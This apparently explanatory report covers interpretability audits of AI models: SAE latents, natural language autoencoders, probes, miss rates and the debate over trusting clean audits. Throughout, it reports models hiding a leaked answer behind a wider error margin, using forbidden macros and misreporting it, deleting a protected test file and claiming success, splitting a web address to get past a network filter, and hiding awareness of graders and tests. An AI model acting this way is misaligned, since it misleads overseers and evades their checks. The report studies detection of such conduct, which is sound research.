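Steering results made the "unsafe and risky code" latent even harder to interpret. When the team turned it down, the model stopped looking for credentials and tried ordinary methods. Turning it up also reduced the searching, but because the model refused to continue more often. Anthropic suggests that the latent represents both the dangerous action and disapproval of it, so that it can introduce the idea of the action at low strength and trigger a refusal at high strength. An auditor therefore can't treat the latent's activity as a measure of bad intent.

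The evidence is better in a case where another early version cheated. Its instructions prohibited it from reading certain database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted this answer without disclosing the leak and, to avoid suspicion, reported a wider margin of error than necessary. No worrying latents were active when it wrote the search, which suggests the leak was an accident. Latents for cheating became active when the answer appeared, and latents for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation became active as the model chose the margin.

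Here the labels matched the concealment, unlike the labels of most of the deception latents in *The Secret Agenda*. But Anthropic picked this transcript because the behaviour was already known to be bad. A person could also have caught the deception without a dictionary by reading the model's visible reasoning, where it had written that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

### Natural language autoencoders

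By the time of this audit, Anthropic was also using a tool that describes activations in sentences. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The first, called the verbaliser, receives one activation h and writes a short text z about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to recover the activation as ĥ. Training reduces

‖h − ĥ‖²

averaged over many activations. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts from which the reconstructor can recover h more accurately.

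This objective does not require the text to be readable or true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started both models as copies of the model under study and first trained them on summaries of ordinary text. They also added a penalty to keep the verbaliser's writing close to normal language. After training on the summaries alone, the pair explained about 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 60 and 80 per cent.

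An NLA doesn't depend on an activation being a sparse sum of directions, so it may recover information that an SAE can't. Its output is in sentences, which can also express a relation, such as "the user seems to be a Russian speaker writing in English". An analyst given a list of latents would have to piece that relation together.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The NLA's texts suggested that the model was persistently representing the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the team to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

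NLAs also did better than SAEs at finding the planted objective in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Agents with an NLA could identify it without access to the model's training data, even though the NLA's own training data contained nothing about the invented Oxford study. The NLA's texts sometimes named the study directly. The NLA began as a copy of the target model, so it had inherited some knowledge of the study, and the team thinks the NLA's training drew that knowledge out.

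NLAs invent details. One described a passage about Korean historical records as mentioning a specific chronicle that does not appear in it. Claims about a passage's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and true claims were more likely than false ones to recur across several tokens. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Researchers can check a claim about a text by reading the text, but they can't do this for a claim that the model is planning to deceive someone. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it might infer a plausible motive that the activation doesn't contain.

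Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the texts as sources of hypotheses and test them with other methods. In one case, a calculator gave Opus 4.6 the wrong answer, 492, and the model reported the right one, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's texts referred to deception, but only on the token where the model gave its answer. The team took this to mean that the model had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. Tracing the computation through SAE latents supported a simpler account, in which the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator and relied more on its own result.

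### Grader awareness that SAEs missed

The clearest case of SAEs missing something in these audits is a model's awareness that a program is grading its work. Mythos Preview had instructions to complete a task without macros (small automated scripts). It used one anyway and claimed otherwise in an unused variable it added to its code. In another task, it deleted a test file it was not allowed to modify, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. In both cases, the NLA's texts described concern about a grader, although the model never mentioned one in its visible text.

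In the second case, the SAE had an active latent for knowingly breaking rules but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusted the NLA because the idea recurred on about a tenth of the tokens, and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the relevant latent.

Anthropic reported the same problem two months later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5 but more safeguards. The team tried to measure grader awareness with SAEs and could not. The *System Card* suggests that the dictionaries lacked the right latents or that the method of interpreting latents was inadequate. In this report's terms, the information may have been lost or misread. It may also have been scattered, because Anthropic describes grader awareness as a complex concept made up of simpler ones.

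Two other tests make it less likely that the NLA invented the grader. The team derived several directions for grader awareness by comparing the model's activations on prompts that mentioned grading with those on similar prompts that did not. In the training environments where the NLA's output indicated the most awareness, transcripts that it classified as aware also aligned more strongly with these directions. Subtracting such directions from the activations made the model less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct or announce that it was following instructions. The model also earned less reward.

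The activations therefore contained information about grading that affected what the model wrote, and a simple direction captured part of that information. This suggests that the SAE's structure did not cause the miss, since a single latent could have represented that direction. Anthropic also thinks that more targeted training data might help. A probe on the SAE's latents would help show whether the information was lost or spread across latents, but the team reports only the comparison with activations. These experiments used a somewhat different version of Mythos 5, and the effects were mostly on the style of its messages.

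To monitor Mythos 5 routinely, Anthropic trained probes for its areas of concern and ran them on every transcript during most of the later training. An automated investigator then examined flagged transcripts, mainly with an NLA. In one transcript, the model had no permission to use the internet, and a filter had blocked its first attempt. The model then split a web address into pieces to get past the filter. Its visible reasoning described this step as a check on whether the network worked, while the NLA's texts described it as a trick to bypass the filter.

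### Suppressing awareness of tests

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so auditors also try to suppress that recognition. In automated tests of Mythos Preview, 7.6 per cent of the model's turns showed signs that it thought it was being tested, though in most of those turns it did not say so. In ordinary coding work inside Anthropic, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed such signs.

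Anthropic weakened three directions related to tests, monitoring and behaving differently when unobserved. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, and the largest change was greater cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. Deception increased slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. If the directions captured the model's awareness of tests, this is modest evidence that the model was not hiding serious deception during tests.

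That condition is hard to check. Anthropic measured test awareness in Mythos 5 using probes, an NLA and questions put to the model afterwards. All three separated tests from real use, but they agreed only weakly. The steering results were also less clear. Weakening one direction increased misaligned behaviour, but some unrelated control directions had effects of comparable size, so part of the increase may have come simply from disturbing the activations.

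### Why detections don't give a miss rate

A system card can describe many episodes that latents helped to find, but readers can't tell from these how many the latents missed. Thirty detected episodes could be thirty out of forty or thirty out of three thousand. To calculate a miss rate, researchers need a set of cases that they know to be positive without relying on the latents.

In one test, Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, and it often wrote in its reasoning that the situation might be a test. The NLA detected this suspicion less often than a reader of the reasoning did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had applied the NLA to only 50 random tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, and its output showed no sign of the suspicion even for tokens next to where the model had written it.

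Reading more transcripts can help when a latent detects deception only occasionally. If a latent has an independent 1 per cent chance of detecting each deceptive transcript, it has a 99 per cent chance of detecting at least one of 500. But if the dictionary has no latent for this kind of deception, it may miss all 500.

When researchers plant behaviours in models, they know how many there are to find and can calculate the share that an audit finds. An agent that Anthropic developed to audit Claude 4 found seven of ten. But the rate depends on how researchers plant the behaviour. In *AuditBench*, audits succeeded 51 per cent of the time on average for the easiest type of model and 22 per cent for the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that narrow training of this kind may leave traces that are easier to find than those of an aim that developed gradually. All 56 of their models had a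 planted behaviour, so the main results don't show how often an auditor would report a problem in a harmless model.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two models that were not saboteurs. A person working with an automated auditor identified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's own summary and scores exposed only one saboteur, because clear evidence in individual transcripts got lost among thousands of others.

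The audit examined behaviour rather than latents, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. The sample was also very small, with only three saboteurs. A method that catches each saboteur 37 per cent of the time would catch all three in about one audit in twenty.

### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models like the one under audit are strategically deceptive, and that an audit detects 60 per cent of these and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of the others. The audit then misses 40 deceptive models and clears 810 honest ones. A clean audit therefore lowers the probability that a model is deceptive from 10 per cent to 4.7 per cent (40 of 850).

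If the audit detects only 20 per cent, it misses 80 deceptive models and still clears 810 honest ones. The probability after a clean audit is then 80/890, or 9.0 per cent, so the result has barely changed anything. In general,

P(deceptive | clean) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

where p is the prior probability, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. With p and f both at 10 per cent, the results are:

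| Detection rate | Probability after a clean audit | Probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.0% | 18% |
| 60% | 4.7% | 40% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 51% |

Even an alarm is far from proof. The value of a clean result depends mainly on the detection rate, which nobody knows for strategic deception in a released model. The figures of 60 and 20 per cent are illustrative, although they happen to be close to the success rate of the best tool in *AuditBench* and the average rate for its hardest models, respectively.

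A second audit helps if it fails in different cases from the first. With two independent audits that each detect 60 per cent, the probability after two clean results is 2.1 per cent. If the second audit misses exactly the models the first missed and raises the same false alarms, the probability stays at 4.7 per cent. An SAE and a probe on the same layer may well miss the same things, especially if the same people chose the concepts for both. An SAE and a behavioural test are more likely to fail independently, unless the model deceives only when it detects no signs of testing.

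### Reporting coverage

To let readers judge a clean result, an audit report would need to state what the audit could have found. For an audit based on dictionaries, this includes:

- the layers, tokens and version of the model that the dictionary covered, and what kind of text it learned from
- the dictionary's size and reconstruction error, measured on the kind of work the model was doing in the audit
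- the concepts on the list, the latents that represented them, and any concepts for which the team found no latent
- how many transcripts the pipeline examined, flagged and discarded, and what proportion of the discarded ones a person checked
- detection rates on planted behaviours and false-alarm rates on harmless models, given separately for each method of planting
- cases in which another tool found something that the dictionary had missed

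The choice of layer can determine what an audit finds. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint referred to reward-model bias, while NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only specific biases. The SAE for Mythos Preview also used a layer about two-thirds of the way through. Layers in different models don't correspond exactly, but an auditor who relies on one layer could miss the aim that links a set of odd behaviors.

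The Mythos Preview card gives the approximate layer, the kinds of concept and the threshold, and it reports the missing latent for grader awareness. Its account of the monitoring pipeline omits the size of the dictionary, the number of transcripts sampled and any detection rate on planted behaviours. Readers can therefore see that the pipeline finds real problems, but can't calculate how much a lack of findings should reassure them.

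### The dispute over relying on audits

Anthropic makes the main case for relying on such audits, though it does not rely on interpretability alone. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic is "fairly confident" that it can test the model for major alignment problems. It argues that it can build tests from realistic records of internal use, that earlier models behaved after release much as their audits had predicted, and that suppressing test awareness had limited effects. It rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low, according to a correction that Anthropic (2026) made to the card's summary in late June. Treutlein and colleagues offer some direct support, since their audit caught models that sabotaged openly, but they say that models trained to hide sabotage, or able to recognise tests, still need to be studied.

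Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that NLAs could work on a model that lies. The verbaliser is rewarded in training for describing the activation fully, so it may report what the model would conceal if asked. But they also warn that a model may be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model with a planted trigger might be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods could detect it.

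Barez and colleagues are more doubtful, finding it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly. They warn that guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. Sheshadri and colleagues make the narrower criticism that benchmarks using only one way of planting behaviours can create false confidence in tools that fail on harder targets. Anthropic shares some of this concern, warning in the Mythos Preview card that without further progress its current methods "could easily be inadequate" for much more advanced systems.

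Both sides agree that these tools find real problems. They disagree mainly about how far to trust a clean result, and the answer depends on the model being audited. If a model behaves badly in tests, behavioural evidence may be enough, and an SAE or NLA mainly helps investigators find the cause. Internal evidence matters most when a model recognises tests and behaves well in them, because its behaviour is then much weaker evidence. The detection rate is also least certain for such models, because the known examples come mostly from models that researchers trained to misbehave or whose misconduct was visible in their transcripts.
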